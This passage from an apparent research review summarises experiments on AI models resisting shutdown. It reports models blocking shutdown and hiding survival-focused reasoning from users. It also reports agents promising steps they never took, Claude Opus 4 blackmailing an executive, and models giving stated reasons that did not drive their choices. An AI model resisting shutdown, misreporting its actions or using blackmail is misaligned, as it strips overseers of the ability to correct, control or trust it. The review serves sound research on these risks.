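How much an agent loses by resisting is the least tested of the three factors. Outside review lowered blocking in the *SurvAIval* scenarios by only four points, which could be chance, and monitoring made no clear difference in *Instrumental Choices*. But being watched adds to that loss only if the agent cares what observers think or expects them to act. A better test would attach a definite loss to resisting and vary its size.

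*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) is about incentives for good work and provides little evidence on shutdown. In 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks, adding motivational wording to the prompt had no detectable effect on success, though an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect. Giving agents more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but this may show only that the agents became more capable. The larger experiments are simulations that have the agent's response to incentives built in.

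A model's measured resistance varies between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64% of runs in *SurvAIval*, took the shortcut in 17% in *Instrumental Choices*, and failed to comply in at most 1.1% of *ShutdownMod*'s tests with verification. Zhang and colleagues define resistance broadly, counting cases where the model protests before complying or hands the decision back to the person. Their simulated person also stays silent after handing over the decision, whereas Biyani and colleagues' tests begin with an explicit order to stop.

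### How far to trust a model's stated reasons

Several of these conclusions rely on what the models wrote. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini's reasoning often included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This appeared in 33% of non-compliant runs without an advance instruction to allow shutdown, and in 89% of the non-compliant runs with one, which were fewer. They treated this as a hypothesis and tested it by rewriting the instructions, which gives stronger evidence than the reasoning alone.

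Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. In 35 of the 79 runs in which the model resisted, this reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, but the model told the person so in only 17 of them. The reasoning mentioned survival in 4% of runs when the agent faced restriction, and in 45–67% under every other condition.

An agent's promises are even less reliable. In 35% of runs with resistance, the agent said it would take the required step and never did. Researchers who read only the conversations would have counted many of these runs as compliance.

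Models sometimes say they think a situation is a test, but these statements are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Believing the situation was real may have made blackmail more likely, or whatever led to the blackmail may also have led the model to call the situation real. Kimi K3 called Zhang and colleagues' scenarios a probable test in 95% of the runs with recorded reasoning, but resisted in 29%.

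Migliarini and colleagues give the clearest examples of models stating reasons that did not determine their decisions. When cast as the deployed system, models often objected that switching would be expensive or risky, although the scenario mentioned no such problems. When the same models were cast as the candidate and given the same scores, they dismissed the expense and risk as negligible.
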